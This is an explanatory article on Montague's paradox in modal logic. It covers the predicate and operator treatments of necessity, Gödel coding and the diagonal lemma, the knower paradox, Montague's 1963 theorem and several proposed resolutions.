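# Montague's paradox: necessity as a predicate of sentences

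## Necessity as an operator and as a predicate of sentences

Montague's paradox is a result in modal logic, the study of reasoning about what must be or could be the case. In 1963, the American logician Richard Montague proved that if "is necessary" is a predicate of sentences and obeys a few modest laws that seem beyond question, those laws contradict elementary arithmetic. There are closely related results in the theory of truth and the theory of formal proof.

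Until the 1960s logicians expressed necessity either as an operator or as a predicate of sentences, and afterwards nearly all of them used the operator. In *Modal Predicates*, Halbach (2020) attributes the change partly to Montague's theorem but more to possible-worlds semantics, the method of Saul Kripke and others that treats necessity as truth in every possible world. Nobody at the time had a comparable semantics for the predicate.

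### Two ways of writing it

English grammar lets us divide the sentence "It is necessary that 9 is odd" in two ways. If we divide it after "that", the rest is a complete sentence, "9 is odd", and the phrase in front works like the adverb "necessarily". If we divide it before "that", the rest is a noun phrase, "that 9 is odd", and "is necessary" is a predicate that applies to whatever the noun phrase stands for, much as "is red" applies to an apple. The second reading is easier to see when the sentence is reordered as "That 9 is odd is necessary."

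Necessity can be formalized as an operator or as a predicate. Let A be the sentence "9 is odd". Modal logicians usually write □A, where the box is an operator, an expression that attaches to a sentence to form a new sentence, as the negation sign ¬ does. The alternative is N(⌜A⌝), where N is a predicate like "is prime" and so attaches to names. The corner marks form a name of the sentence A, as quotation marks do.

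### Carnap, Quine and the quotation marks

The two notations reflect the distinction between using an expression and mentioning it. "Cicero denounced Catiline" uses the name "Cicero" to talk about a man, while "'Cicero' has six letters" mentions the name to talk about the name itself. Similarly, □A uses the sentence A, and N(⌜A⌝) mentions it.

Modern modal logic began before logicians carefully observed this distinction. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis disliked the logicians' habit of reading "if A then B" as "A implies B", because on that reading a false sentence implies everything. He therefore introduced a stricter implication, written □(A → B) in present notation. *Modal syntactic predicates and their semantics* (Laan 2025) traces the predicate approach to criticism of this work by Rudolf Carnap in 1934 and W. V. Quine from 1943 on. The critics held that "implies" is a verb that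 belongs between names of sentences, whereas "if ... then" joins the sentences themselves. In *Modalities and Intensional Languages*, Ruth Barcan Marcus, a pioneer of modal logic with quantifiers, reports Quine's suggestion that modal logic was "conceived in sin", the sin of confusing use and mention, and that "is necessary" ought to have been a predicate of sentences all along.

Quine had argued for the predicate before the jibe was made. In *Notes on Existence and Necessity*, Quine (1943) identified a sense of "necessarily" in which placing the word before a statement yields a truth if and only if the statement is analytic, that is, true by virtue of the meanings of its words. "Necessarily no spinster is married" is then equivalent to "'No spinster is married' is analytic". The two forms are related in the same way as ¬(9 < 7), which uses a denial sign, and "'9 < 7' is false", which puts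 the inequality in quotation marks and adds a predicate.

Quine preferred to write necessity with quotation marks because of what happens when one name replaces another. 9 is necessarily greater than 7. In 1943 astronomers counted nine planets, so "9" and "the number of planets" stood for the same number. Yet "The number of planets is necessarily greater than 7" is false, since the solar system could have had fewer. Normally, exchanging two names for the same thing cannot turn a truth into a falsehood, but it can inside quotation marks, where the name is only a piece of spelling. Quine took this as evidence that "necessarily" already behaves like a pair of quotation marks, and he thought it would be clearer to write them. His conclusion covered only analytic necessity. For physical necessity, he said, the first problem was to formulate the notion exactly.

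Quine's later paper "Three Grades of Modal Involvement" distinguishes three uses of "Nec", which Speaks (2005) sets out in *Quine on necessity, extensionality, and essentialism*. In Nec '9 > 5' the word is a predicate applied to a quotation. In nec (9 > 5) it is an operator on a complete statement, which is harmless as long as it can be read as shorthand for the version with quotation marks. In ∃x nec (x > 5), "something is necessarily greater than 5", a quantifier outside the operator binds a variable inside it. The shorthand reading fails here because the quotation 'x > 5' names a particular expression, and a quantifier outside the quotation cannot bind the letter inside it. Quine was suspicious of this binding of variables, and the plain predicate seemed the most respectable of the three uses, but Montague's theorem concerns the plain predicate.

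Formulas with the necessity operator can be translated mechanically into formulas with the predicate. Halbach gives the translation, whose idea goes back to Carnap. It replaces each □B with N applied to the name of the translation of B and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. So □A becomes N(⌜A⌝), and □□A becomes N(⌜N(⌜A⌝)⌝). This leaves open whether the translation preserves provability. There is no comparably simple translation from predicate to operator.

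### What the predicate adds

The reason there is none is the main argument for the predicate. Philosophers constantly make general claims about necessity, such as "every analytic truth is necessary". With predicates this is a single sentence:

∀x(An(x) → N(x))

where An(x) abbreviates "x is an analytic truth". With operators the corresponding string is not a sentence at all. The variable x takes the place of a name, and □x is ill-formed for the reason that ¬x is: neither sign attaches to a name.

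A defender of the operator can instead offer a schema, asserting "if it is analytic that A, then □A" for every sentence A. Halbach finds this unpromising because a schema is an infinite list of sentences, so no single sentence states the doctrine. The problem is worse for a philosopher who rejects the doctrine, since there is no single sentence to negate. Propositional quantifiers avoid this problem. They bind variables that take the place of sentences, as in ∀P(□P → P), and can also express the claim about analyticity. But they have difficulty with claims that combine a predicate and an operator. In "Everything provable in arithmetic is necessary", logicians treat provability as a predicate and necessity as an operator, and one variable cannot fill both kinds of place. Nicolai and Stern, in *A Guide to the Unified Approach to Truth, Modality, and Paradox*, make the same point with "Everything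 Mary believes is true", since the usual formal treatments make truth a predicate and belief an operator.

One can repair this with more apparatus, for example a relation of "expressing" between sentences and propositions. Halbach suspects that the repaired language and the language of predicates would be translatable into each other, and that the paradoxes would then arise in the repaired language too. Nicolai and Stern are more cautious. They want truth, belief and necessity to have the same grammar, and grant that quantification into sentence position might be the right common grammar. The argument seems to show that the box operator alone is too weak for philosophy, but not that the remedy must be a predicate of sentences. Such a predicate is still the simplest remedy on offer, and it stays within ordinary first-order logic.

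The operator can also express some claims that the one-place predicate cannot. For example, one may want to say of each water molecule in a glass that it necessarily contains hydrogen. With the operator, this is ∀x(Wx → □Hx). The predicate cannot express this because the x in N(⌜Hx⌝) is inside a name, where the quantifier cannot bind it. Halbach and Laan both solve this by replacing the predicate with a relation between a formula and the objects that its variables stand for. The one-place predicate N(x) is still enough to produce the paradoxes, because they already arise for whole sentences.

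### Could the sentence have meant something else?

A different objection is to treating sentences as the bearers of necessity. The numeral "9" could have stood for eight. The sentence "9 is odd" would then have been false, and a false sentence is not necessary. So even if "9 is odd" is necessary, it is not necessary that it is. If A is this sentence, N(⌜A⌝) would be true and N(⌜N(⌜A⌝)⌝) false because of how English uses the numeral, not because of any fact about the number nine. Halbach finds the argument in a 1947 paper by Casimir Lewy and, earlier, in lectures that G. E. Moore gave in 1925–26.

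Laan separates two worries. The first is that the name ⌜A⌝ might have referred to another sentence, and stipulating that it names the same sentence in every possible situation is enough to rule this out. The second is that the sentence itself might have had another meaning, and Laan answers this with two replies from the literature on truth. Anil Gupta reads "'9 is odd' is true" as "'9 is odd' is true, where it means what it actually means". Christopher Peacocke reads it as "'9 is odd' is true in L", for some fixed language L such as English. Either reading also works for "is necessary", and on either one a change in how people use the numeral "9" makes no difference. The replies change what the predicate means, but it remains a predicate of sentences.

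### Names made of numbers

To use N(⌜A⌝), we need names for sentences and a theory of the sentences named. Kurt Gödel found in 1931 that arithmetic can provide both. Each symbol is assigned a number, say 11 for "0", 12 for "S" (the sign for "the successor of"), 13 for "=" and 14 for "¬", and a string's code number is the numbers of its symbols written one after another. The sentence 0 = 0 then has the code number 111311, and its negation ¬0 = 0 has the code number 14111311, so negating 0 = 0 corresponds to adding 14,000,000 to its code number. Other operations on strings likewise become operations on numbers, and claims about sentences become claims about numbers. The numeral for a number n is "0" with n copies of "S" in front, and from here on ⌜A⌝ is the numeral for the code number of A.

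Very little arithmetic is needed. Robinson arithmetic, or Q, has seven axioms:

- 0 is not the successor of any number; different numbers have different successors; every number except 0 is a successor.
- x + 0 = x, and x + S(y) = S(x + y).
- x × 0 = 0, and x × S(y) = (x × y) + x.

Q is weaker than the more familiar Peano arithmetic because it lacks the principle of induction, and it cannot prove even that x + y = y + x for all numbers. But it can prove particular cases. For every function that a computer could calculate, there is a formula with which Q proves the right value for each given input, and the operations on code numbers are functions of this kind. Q also has finitely many axioms, so we can join them with "and" into a single sentence to which N can apply.

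### Building a fixed point

The aim is to construct a sentence that attributes some chosen property F to its own code number. The sentence cannot contain the numeral for that number. In the coding above, a string's code number is always greater than the number of its symbols, and the numeral for n has n + 1 symbols, so the numeral would be longer than the sentence containing it.

A sentence can still refer to itself without containing its own name, as *Syntax, Truth, Paradox* (Halbach and Rossi 2024) illustrates with a trick of Quine's that works in plain English. Putting the words "is not necessary when preceded by its own quotation" after their own quotation produces a sentence which states that a certain string is not necessary, and that string is the sentence itself. The sentence refers to itself by describing how to form it from a shorter phrase.

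The arithmetical version follows the same recipe, with code numbers for quotations.

1. Take any formula B(x) with a free place marked by x, and put the formula's own numeral into that place. This gives the sentence B(⌜B(x)⌝). If B(x) is "x is even", the new sentence is true just in case the code number of "x is even" is even.
2. A computer could find the code number of B(⌜B(x)⌝) from that of B(x). There is therefore an arithmetical formula D(x, y) that relates the two, and for each B(x) Q proves ∀y(D(⌜B(x)⌝, y) ↔ y = ⌜B(⌜B(x)⌝)⌝).
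3. Now let F(x) be the property of interest, and let G(x) be the formula ∃y(D(x, y) ∧ F(y)). In words: the number that results from treating formula number x as in step 1 has the property F.
4. Treat G(x) itself in this way. Call the resulting sentence S, so that S is G(⌜G(x)⌝), or written out, ∃y(D(⌜G(x)⌝, y) ∧ F(y)).
5. By step 2, with G in place of B, the only y for which D(⌜G(x)⌝, y) holds is the code number of G(⌜G(x)⌝). But that sentence is S. Hence Q proves that S is equivalent to ∃y(y = ⌜S⌝ ∧ F(y)), and this is just a long way of writing F(⌜S⌝).

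So for every formula F(x) there is a sentence S such that Q proves

S ↔ F(⌜S⌝).

This is the diagonal lemma, and S is a fixed point of F. Laan proves a stronger form for a language with its own symbols for quotation and substitution. In that language, some term t satisfies t = ⌜F(t)⌝, so the sentence F(t) does contain a name of itself.

The formula F need not belong to pure arithmetic. We can add the predicate N to the language, give it a code number, and take ¬N(x) as F(x), without assuming any laws about N. By the lemma, there is then a sentence S such that S ↔ ¬N(⌜S⌝), so S is equivalent to the statement that S is not necessary.

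With the box, the construction stops at step 3, because F(y) must have a place for a variable that ranges over numbers, and ¬□y, like □x, is not a formula. The only way to get S under the box is to write S itself there, but then ¬□S is longer than S and cannot be the same sentence. The usual logics of necessity also do not prove any equivalence of the form S ↔ ¬□S. This is why, as Halbach observes, operators produce no such paradox unless someone deliberately adds diagonalisation to the system, as some logicians have. This protection is limited, because if a truth predicate T is added alongside the box, □T(x), "x is necessarily true", again has a variable in the right place.

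### Tarski's theorem

The lemma's best-known application concerns truth. One would expect a truth predicate T to satisfy

T(⌜A⌝) ↔ A

for every sentence A: "9 is odd" is true if and only if 9 is odd. Alfred Tarski showed that no consistent theory containing Q can prove all these equivalences for the sentences of its own language. Apply the lemma to ¬T(x), which yields a sentence L such that the theory proves

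L ↔ ¬T(⌜L⌝).

The expected equivalence for L itself is

T(⌜L⌝) ↔ L.

Together they give T(⌜L⌝) ↔ ¬T(⌜L⌝), a contradiction. L is an arithmetical version of the ancient liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". The proof works whether one tries to define T in arithmetical terms or adds it as a new primitive. The phrase "of its own language" matters because a richer language can have a truth predicate for the sentences of a poorer one.

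This does not yet rule out a necessity predicate, because only one direction of Tarski's equivalence is plausible for N. That direction is the schema N(⌜A⌝) → A, called factivity, which says that what is necessary is true. The converse, A → N(⌜A⌝), would make every truth necessary, so anyone who distinguishes necessity from truth rejects it. A defender of the predicate can therefore replace the converse with the much weaker principle that whatever is provable is necessary. Montague's theorem shows that even this principle is too strong to combine with factivity.

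## The knower paradox and Montague's theorem

Montague reached his theorem through a puzzle about knowledge. In 1960 he and the American philosopher David Kaplan published "A Paradox Regained", about a condemned prisoner who seems able to prove that his execution cannot take place.

### The surprise hanging

A judge tells a prisoner that he will be hanged at noon on one day of the following week, and that he will not know which day until that morning. The prisoner argues that no day is possible. If he were still alive on the evening before the last day, he would know that he would be hanged the next day, so the hanging cannot be on the last day. That makes the second-to-last day the latest possible date, and the same argument excludes it. Working backwards, he excludes the whole week. *Epistemic Paradoxes*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a student who reasons the same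 way about a surprise test in a class that meets on Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

In an account published by Cambridge University Press, the hangman arrives on Thursday morning, the prisoner is astonished, and the judge's decree turns out to be correct. Michael Scriven was the first to notice this sequel, in which the prisoner's proof that the decree is false helps to make it true. Without the sequel, one might agree with D. J. O'Connor, an earlier commentator, that the puzzle is "rather frivolous".

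Kaplan and Montague looked for an exact wording of the decree from which a contradiction really follows. Their version refers to itself and reads roughly, "Unless the prisoner knows that this decree is false, the hangman will come on one of the listed days without the prisoner knowing beforehand that he will come that day." The paradox does not depend on the number of days, and Kaplan and Montague reduced it to zero. With no days left, the decree is true exactly when the prisoner knows that it is false. It therefore reduces to the sentence "A knows that the present statement is false", where A is anyone who knows things.

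### Deriving the contradiction

De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack's Criteria*, set out the 1960 argument step by step. Let K(x) mean "A knows x". The sentence about A becomes a sentence D for which arithmetic proves

D ↔ K(⌜¬D⌝).

The diagonal lemma supplies D when we apply it to the formula "A knows the negation of sentence number x". Kaplan and Montague worked in what they called elementary syntax, a theory with names for expressions and axioms about them, and Q is strong enough to serve. They also used a formula I(x, y), meaning that sentence y is derivable from sentence x within the theory. Their three assumptions are:

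- E1: K(⌜¬D⌝) → ¬D. If A knows ¬D, then ¬D is so.
- E2: K(⌜E1⌝). A knows E1.
- E3: (I(⌜E1⌝, ⌜¬D⌝) ∧ K(⌜E1⌝)) → K(⌜¬D⌝). If ¬D is derivable from E1 and A knows E1, then A knows ¬D.

The contradiction takes eight lines.

1. D ↔ K(⌜¬D⌝), by the diagonal lemma.
2. K(⌜¬D⌝) → ¬D. This is E1.
3. D → ¬D, from 1 and 2.
4. ¬D, from 3, since a sentence that implies its own negation is false.
5. I(⌜E1⌝, ⌜¬D⌝). Lines 1 to 4 derive ¬D from E1, and the theory can verify that they do.
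6. K(⌜E1⌝). This is E2.
7. K(⌜¬D⌝), from 5 and 6 by E3.
8. D, from 1 and 7. This contradicts line 4.

A is in the prisoner's position. She has an argument that D is false and knows its premise, so she knows that D is false. But D states only that she knows D is false, so D is true.

The assumptions are weaker than they look, since each concerns particular sentences. E3 requires only that A know one consequence of what A knows, and the derivation of that consequence is four lines long. It does not require A to know every such consequence, which would be an absurd assumption about a human being.

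E3 also differs from the usual closure principle in the logic of knowledge, as de Vos and colleagues point out. The usual principle is that if A knows B and knows that B implies C, then she knows C. E3 requires only that A know B and that C be derivable from B, and she need not know that it is derivable. The derivation here also uses line 1, a theorem of arithmetic and not of pure logic. So E3 extends A's knowledge to a consequence that depends on some arithmetic, whether or not she knows any. Montague's later theorem removes this feature.

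### The short proof

Negating both sides of line 1 gives ¬D ↔ ¬K(⌜¬D⌝), so ¬D is equivalent to the statement that A does not know ¬D. The modern proof of Montague's result starts from a sentence of this simpler kind, with necessity in place of knowledge. Dean (2014), in *Montague's Paradox, Informal Provability, and Explicit Modal Logic*, states that an arithmetical theory is inconsistent if its language has a predicate that satisfies factivity and necessitation. Necessitation is the rule that if the theory proves a sentence φ, it also proves N(⌜φ⌝). Petzolt (2008), in *A Paradox Remains*, lists the same assumptions, with Q as the arithmetic.

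Let λ be a fixed point of ¬N(x).

1. λ ↔ ¬N(⌜λ⌝), by the diagonal lemma.
2. N(⌜λ⌝) → λ, by factivity.
3. N(⌜λ⌝) → ¬N(⌜λ⌝), from 1 and 2.
4. ¬N(⌜λ⌝), from 3.
5. λ, from 1 and 4.
6. N(⌜λ⌝), from 5 by necessitation. This contradicts line 4.

The proof also works in intuitionistic logic, which rejects the law that every sentence is either true or false, so changing to that logic does not avoid the paradox. To get from line 3 to line 4, suppose N(⌜λ⌝). By line 3, ¬N(⌜λ⌝) follows, which contradicts the supposition, so the supposition is false. Intuitionists prove negations in the same way, and the argument does not assume that λ is either necessary or not.

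The corresponding laws for an operator are consistent. If we erase every box from a derivation that uses □A → A and the rule leading from A to □A, the law becomes A → A and the rule leads from A to A. What remains is a derivation in ordinary logic, which cannot reach a contradiction. The same argument fails for the predicate because it would need a formula N(x) that makes N(⌜A⌝) equivalent to A for every sentence A. Such a formula would be a truth predicate, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

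### Theorem 1 of 1963

A defender of the predicate might object to line 6. The proof of λ uses both arithmetic and factivity, and necessitation treats the result as necessary all the same. Perhaps only the truths of logic are necessary, and neither the axioms of Q nor a law about N belongs to logic. Theorem 1 of Montague's 1963 paper "Syntactical Treatments of Modality" meets much of this objection in advance, because it replaces the rule with weaker and more specific conditions. Suppose that a theory proves the following for all sentences A and B:

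1. Q, the conjunction of the axioms of Robinson arithmetic.
2. Factivity: N(⌜A⌝) → A.
3. Necessity of factivity: N(⌜N(⌜A⌝) → A⌝).
4. Closure: N(⌜A → B⌝) → (N(⌜A⌝) → N(⌜B⌝)).
5. N(⌜A⌝), whenever A is an axiom of logic.

Then the theory is inconsistent.

Conditions 4 and 5 together make every theorem of logic necessary, not only the axioms. One can set up first-order logic so that every theorem follows from the axioms by repeated use of a single rule, which infers B from A → B and A. By closure, if A → B and A are both necessary, so is B.

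For the proof, the diagonal lemma supplies a sentence χ for which Q proves

χ ↔ N(⌜Q → ¬χ⌝).

In words, χ is equivalent to the statement that, necessarily, if the axioms of arithmetic hold, then χ is false. Let R be the sentence Q → ¬χ, so that χ is equivalent to N(⌜R⌝).

1. Q → (χ ↔ N(⌜R⌝)). This is a theorem of pure logic, because the equivalence is derivable from Q.
2. (N(⌜R⌝) → R) → R. This is a theorem of pure logic too. Suppose that N(⌜R⌝) → R, and suppose Q and χ as well. By line 1, N(⌜R⌝), and hence R. But R is Q → ¬χ, which with Q gives ¬χ and contradicts χ. So on the supposition that N(⌜R⌝) → R, Q implies ¬χ, and that is R.
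3. N(⌜(N(⌜R⌝) → R) → R⌝), from 2, since theorems of logic are necessary.
4. N(⌜N(⌜R⌝) → R⌝), by the necessity of factivity.
5. N(⌜R⌝), from 3 and 4 by closure.
6. R, from 5 by factivity. Written out, this is Q → ¬χ.
7. ¬χ, from 6, since the theory proves Q.
8. χ, from 1 and 5, again since the theory proves Q. This contradicts line 7.

The proof uses closure only to derive a third necessity claim from two that the theory has already proved, so a rule permitting that step could replace the schema in condition 4.

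The fixed point contains Q so that the theorem does not have to assume that arithmetic is necessary. If Montague had used the simpler sentence χ ↔ N(⌜¬χ⌝), which is the knower's D with N for K, the counterpart of line 2 would depend on the diagonal lemma, and so on the axioms of Q. It would be a theorem of arithmetic rather than logic, and line 3 would follow only if those axioms were necessary. With Q as the antecedent, the conditional is a theorem of logic, just as "if these axioms hold, 2 + 2 = 4" is a truth of logic even if the axioms are in doubt. Q can serve as an antecedent only because it has finitely many axioms, since a sentence cannot be infinitely long. The theory still has to prove Q, but the theorem applies even to a philosopher who accepts arithmetic as true and reserves necessity for logic, as long as that philosopher counts factivity itself as necessary.

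The five conditions are the assumptions of the knower paradox in general form.

| Knower paradox (1960) | Theorem 1 (1963) |
|---|---|
| Elementary syntax, which proves D ↔ K(⌜¬D⌝) | Condition 1: the theory proves Q |
| E1: if A knows ¬D, then ¬D | Condition 2: factivity, for every sentence |
| E2: A knows E1 | Condition 3: necessity of factivity, for every sentence |
| E3: A knows ¬D if it is derivable from E1 and she knows E1 | Conditions 4 and 5: closure, and the necessity of logical axioms |

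The theorem does not hold without condition 3. Let N(x) mean "x is a theorem of pure logic", and let the theory be Peano arithmetic. This theory proves all the axioms of Q, and on this reading of N it satisfies closure and the condition on logical axioms. It also proves factivity, since for each sentence A it proves that if A is a theorem of logic, then A. But these conditionals are arithmetical statements about what can be derived in logic, and most of them are not theorems of logic, so condition 3 fails and no contradiction follows. A predicate can therefore be factive, provided that some instances of its factivity do not fall under it.

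### A stronger theorem than Tarski's

Tarski's theorem rules out a predicate that satisfies both factivity and its converse, A → N(⌜A⌝). The short version of Montague's result keeps factivity and weakens the converse to the rule of necessitation. The rule follows from the converse but does not imply it, so Montague's result excludes every predicate that Tarski's does, and others too. The same holds for Theorem 1, because a truth predicate would satisfy all five of its conditions. For instance, it would apply to each instance of factivity, because each is provable.

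In the short proof, lines 1 to 5 are the liar argument with N for "is true". The weaker principle is enough because the argument needs to pass from λ to N(⌜λ⌝) only at line 6, and by then it has proved λ. Halbach and Horsten (2021), in *Self-Referential Gettier Sentences*, accordingly call the paradox a slight strengthening of the liar and name it the Montague–Tarski paradox. They add that it applies equally to knowledge, to apriority (being knowable without experience) and to various other notions. Lindström, in *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar*, describes the results of 1960 and 1963 as generalisations of Tarski's theorem. The change to the proof is slight, but it extends the liar to notions clearly distinct from truth.

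The short proof also applies to provability. The full title of the 1963 paper continues "with Corollaries on Reflexion Principles and Finite Axiomatizability", and the short proof shows how these subjects are connected with necessity. The reflection principle for a theory is the schema "if the theory proves A, then A", which is factivity for the predicate "is provable in the theory". If a theory contains Q and a computer could list its axioms, this predicate is definable in arithmetic. It also obeys necessitation, because any proof of A can be checked within the theory, which therefore proves that A is provable. By the short proof, no consistent theory of this kind proves every instance of its own reflection principle.

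It follows that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, no finite list of axioms can replace its infinitely many. For each finite set of its own axioms, Peano arithmetic proves the reflection principle "if A follows from these axioms, then A". If one such set were enough to derive all the theorems of Peano arithmetic, then Peano arithmetic would in effect prove its own reflection principle, and so it would be inconsistent.

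### Montague's conclusion

Montague concluded that if necessity is a predicate of sentences, then "virtually all of modal logic, even the weak system S1, must be sacrificed". S1 is the weakest of the five systems named after C. I. Lewis. Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, quotes this passage and its sequel, in which Montague says that the Lewis systems have perfectly natural interpretations if necessity is an operator. Hilary Putnam likewise held in 1967 that there is no paradox as long as the box is a connective and not, as Quine had urged, a predicate. In 2025 Laan still gave the paradoxes, above all Montague's, as the reason philosophers take relatively little interest in the necessity predicate.

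The theorem proves only part of this moral, that a predicate cannot obey the five conditions in a theory that contains Q. It leaves open whether an operator is safe in every language, and Grim constructs a language in which one is not. He extends Robinson arithmetic with variables that stand for whole sentences, quantifiers that bind them, and an operator that expresses diagonalisation. He also pairs each formula with a sentence that serves as its code, much as a number does in Gödel's method. The basic system is consistent if Q is. But it has its own diagonal lemma, and an operator for knowledge that applies to the coding sentences leads to the knower's contradiction.

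Grim concludes that the paradox depends on how much a language can express about its own sentences, not on whether "necessary" is grammatically a predicate or an operator. He grants that a critic could call his operators predicates in disguise. The objection has some force, since the operators apply to a code for a sentence and not directly to the sentence they concern. But the critic then can't define an operator as just an expression that takes a sentence and yields a sentence, because Grim's operators fit that definition.

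## Which premise to give up

The short version of Montague's proof uses four assumptions, which Laan lists as factivity, necessitation, the diagonal lemma and the logic that connects them. It also depends on a fifth, that necessity is treated as a predicate. Few philosophers want to drop factivity for necessity or knowledge, since "necessary but false" sounds like a contradiction. Most proposals therefore reject one of the other four.

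### Keeping only the operator

Montague gave up the premise that necessity is a predicate of sentences and treated it as an operator instead. This blocks the proof, because ¬□x is then not a formula and the diagonal lemma can't be applied to it. However, general claims such as "every analytic truth is necessary" can no longer be stated in a single sentence.

This option is also less secure than it looks, as Grim's language with an inconsistent operator shows. That operator applies to a sentence that codes another sentence. Grim adds that the same language can consistently contain a second operator, with the same laws, that applies to the sentence itself. Both can be read as "A is necessary", but only the first leads to a contradiction. A necessity operator is consistent as long as the language cannot apply it to a sentence through a code, which limits what the language can express.

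T. Parent's "modal liar" aims at ordinary modal logic, with no codes. It assumes a proposition p that is equivalent to its own non-necessity, p ↔ ¬□p, and reasons in the system T, which has closure, the law □A → A and the rule of necessitation. As in the short proof, the law □p → p leads to ¬□p, and then to p. The next step would be □p, by necessitation. But necessitation applies only to theorems, and here p depends on an assumption. The contradiction follows only if the equivalence is itself necessary, so the argument amounts to a proof in T of

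¬□(p ↔ ¬□p).

If necessity is an operator, the modal system T refutes the assumption that a sentence is necessarily equivalent to the claim that it is not necessary. Refuting this assumption does not make T inconsistent. The equivalence is harmless if it is merely true, because it holds for every contingent truth. For example, "grass is green" is true but not necessary. If necessity is a predicate, however, the equivalence is a theorem of arithmetic, so a defender of the predicate cannot reject it.

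### Restricting the laws to translated formulas

One can also keep the predicate and its self-referential sentences, but not apply the modal laws to those sentences. The crudest way is to state factivity and necessitation only for sentences without N. The resulting theory is consistent, but its laws do not cover iterated claims such as N(⌜N(⌜A⌝)⌝), which are a large part of modal logic.

In 1986, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proposed a looser restriction, which keeps the laws for every sentence that translates a formula written with an operator. This includes iterated claims, since N(⌜N(⌜A⌝)⌝) translates □□A. They were writing about knowledge representation in artificial intelligence, where a predicate is attractive because it lets a program reason about knowledge in ordinary first-order logic.

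The fixed points are not translations of modal formulas. In a translation, N always applies to the name of a particular sentence, which is itself a translation. Written out, λ has the form ∃y(D(⌜G(x)⌝, y) ∧ ¬N(y)), where N applies to a variable. Factivity for λ is therefore not among the laws, and the proof stops at its second line.

The restricted laws are consistent. A translation contains only finitely many layers of names within names, so we can work through the translations one layer at a time, starting with the sentences that do not contain N, and let N apply to the true ones at each layer. "Necessary" then means no more than "true". This is useless as an account of necessity, but it satisfies all five of Montague's conditions when they are restricted to translated sentences.

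The construction also shows that the theory settles little about other sentences. It works whether or not N applies to λ. If N does not apply to λ, then λ is true and not necessary. If N does apply, then λ is "necessary" and false, and no law of the theory rules this out. The same problem affects sentences that people want to discuss, such as "Every analytic truth is necessary", which also applies N to a variable. The theory can state this doctrine, but its modal laws cover only sentences that the operator could also express, so even someone who proves the doctrine cannot infer that it is necessary.

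Grim notes the obvious objection that such a predicate is really an operator. He lists Brian Skyrms, Tyler Burge and C. Anthony Anderson as others who avoid the knower paradox by restricting the predicate, in their case with a hierarchy. The objection seems fair with regard to the laws the predicate obeys, but the restricted theory refutes Montague's claim that treating necessity as a predicate means giving up nearly all of modal logic.

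### Names without structure

Another proposal keeps the modal laws for every sentence but changes the names used for sentences. Paul Schweizer observed in 1992 that the paradox depends on two separate assumptions about these names. The first is that the language has terms with enough structure for arithmetic and the diagonal lemma. The second is that the modal laws use those same terms to name sentences. One can accept the first assumption and reject the second.

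Stern's *Montague's Theorem and Modal Logic* (2014) develops this idea. Each sentence A receives a new name «A», a constant with no internal structure. The laws use only these names, so factivity becomes N(«A») → A. The language still contains arithmetic and code numbers, so the diagonal lemma still supplies a λ equivalent to ¬N(⌜λ⌝). But ⌜λ⌝ is a numeral, and factivity concerns N(«λ»). Connecting them would require a proof that «λ» = ⌜λ⌝, which is false in Stern's models. The models also rule out diagonalising on the new names directly, because no vocabulary other than N and identity distinguishes one sentence from another.

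With this arrangement the predicate can do everything the box does in propositional (quantifier-free) modal logic. For a wide range of such logics, a formula is a theorem exactly when all its translations hold in the corresponding class of models. Factivity and necessitation both remain unrestricted.

Laan raises two objections. The first concerns claims about things, such as the claim that a particular water molecule necessarily contains hydrogen. To express such claims, the necessity predicate must relate a formula to an object. Let N(«F(x)», a) mean that F(x) is necessarily true of a. Factivity becomes N(«F(x)», a) → F(a), and necessitation lets us infer N(«F(x)», a) from a proof of F(a). Now let F(x) be the formula ¬N(x, x), "x is not necessarily true of itself", and let r be its name.

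1. N(r, r) → ¬N(r, r), by factivity, with r as the object.
2. ¬N(r, r), from 1.
3. N(r, r), from 2 by necessitation. This contradicts line 2.

The proof needs no arithmetic and no diagonal lemma. It has the structure of Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, and it requires only that formulas have names and that these names can refer to objects of the relation. Simplifying the names therefore does not help, and a defender of the predicate needs another remedy for the same paradox. The objection has no force for someone interested only in whole sentences, but much of metaphysics consists of claims about what particular things could or must be, and the operator expresses these without trouble.

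The second objection is that Stern's constants do not name sentences in any useful sense. A sentence has a certain number of letters, and replacing one of its words produces another sentence. Stern intends the constants to stand for sentences, but adding all the truths about quoting sentences and substituting in them would make the theory inconsistent. Laan compares a theory of syntax without these operations to arithmetic without multiplication. Stern could safely add some structure, such as the operation that takes a sentence to its negation, but it is an open question how much more could be added without inconsistency.

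Laan grants that Stern had the limited aim of rebutting Montague's claim that modal logic must be given up if necessity is treated as a predicate. Elsewhere, Stern argues that a satisfactory theory of the necessity predicate does need diagonalisation. The construction succeeds as a rebuttal, at least for propositional modal logic.

### Restricting necessitation

If we keep factivity for every sentence, along with the diagonal lemma and ordinary logic, the first five lines of the short proof still hold. The theory then proves both λ and that λ is not necessary. To keep the theory consistent, we must give up the step from "provable" to "necessary", at least for λ.

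Let F be the instance of factivity that the proof uses, N(⌜λ⌝) → λ. Arithmetic proves F → λ. So if the theorems of arithmetic are necessary and closure holds, λ is necessary if F is. The theory proves that λ is not necessary, so it also proves that F is not necessary, even though it includes factivity as a law.

For necessity this is hard to accept. If F is not necessary, it could have been false, and F is false only if λ is both necessary and false. The theory would imply that although nothing necessary is false, something necessary might have been false. For knowledge the result is easier to accept: a knower whose knowledge is always true does not know one particular conditional about her own knowledge. Samuel Alexander has built consistent systems of this kind. One describes a machine that knows its own code but, in exchange, does not know that whatever it knows is true.

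Someone who takes this course must also restrict closure to derivations that do not rely on factivity, or the paradox returns. Grim presents a version of the knower paradox, due to Robert F. Barnes, that does not assume the knower knows factivity. She need only know some tautology and whatever is derivable from what she knows. "Derivable" here means derivable in the whole system, which has factivity among its axioms. λ is a theorem of that system, so it is derivable from any tautology, and she therefore knows λ.

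Dean rejects the unrestricted rule of necessitation for reasons beyond avoiding the contradiction. He reads N as "there is a proof of" and reconstructs the paradox in a logic with terms for particular proofs, where t:A means "t is a proof of A". In this logic, necessitation splits into several principles about how reasoning within a system can be turned into proofs that its formulas can refer to. Dean argues that one of them, which concerns quantification over proofs, is invalid. His argument does not obviously carry over to necessity, where there may be nothing comparable to a proof to quantify over.

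### "Is necessary" as "is necessarily true"

In 1975 Kripke suggested a way to have both notations. We keep the box, add a truth predicate T, and define N(x) as □T(x), "x is necessarily true". "Every analytic truth is necessary" then becomes the single sentence ∀x(An(x) → □T(x)).

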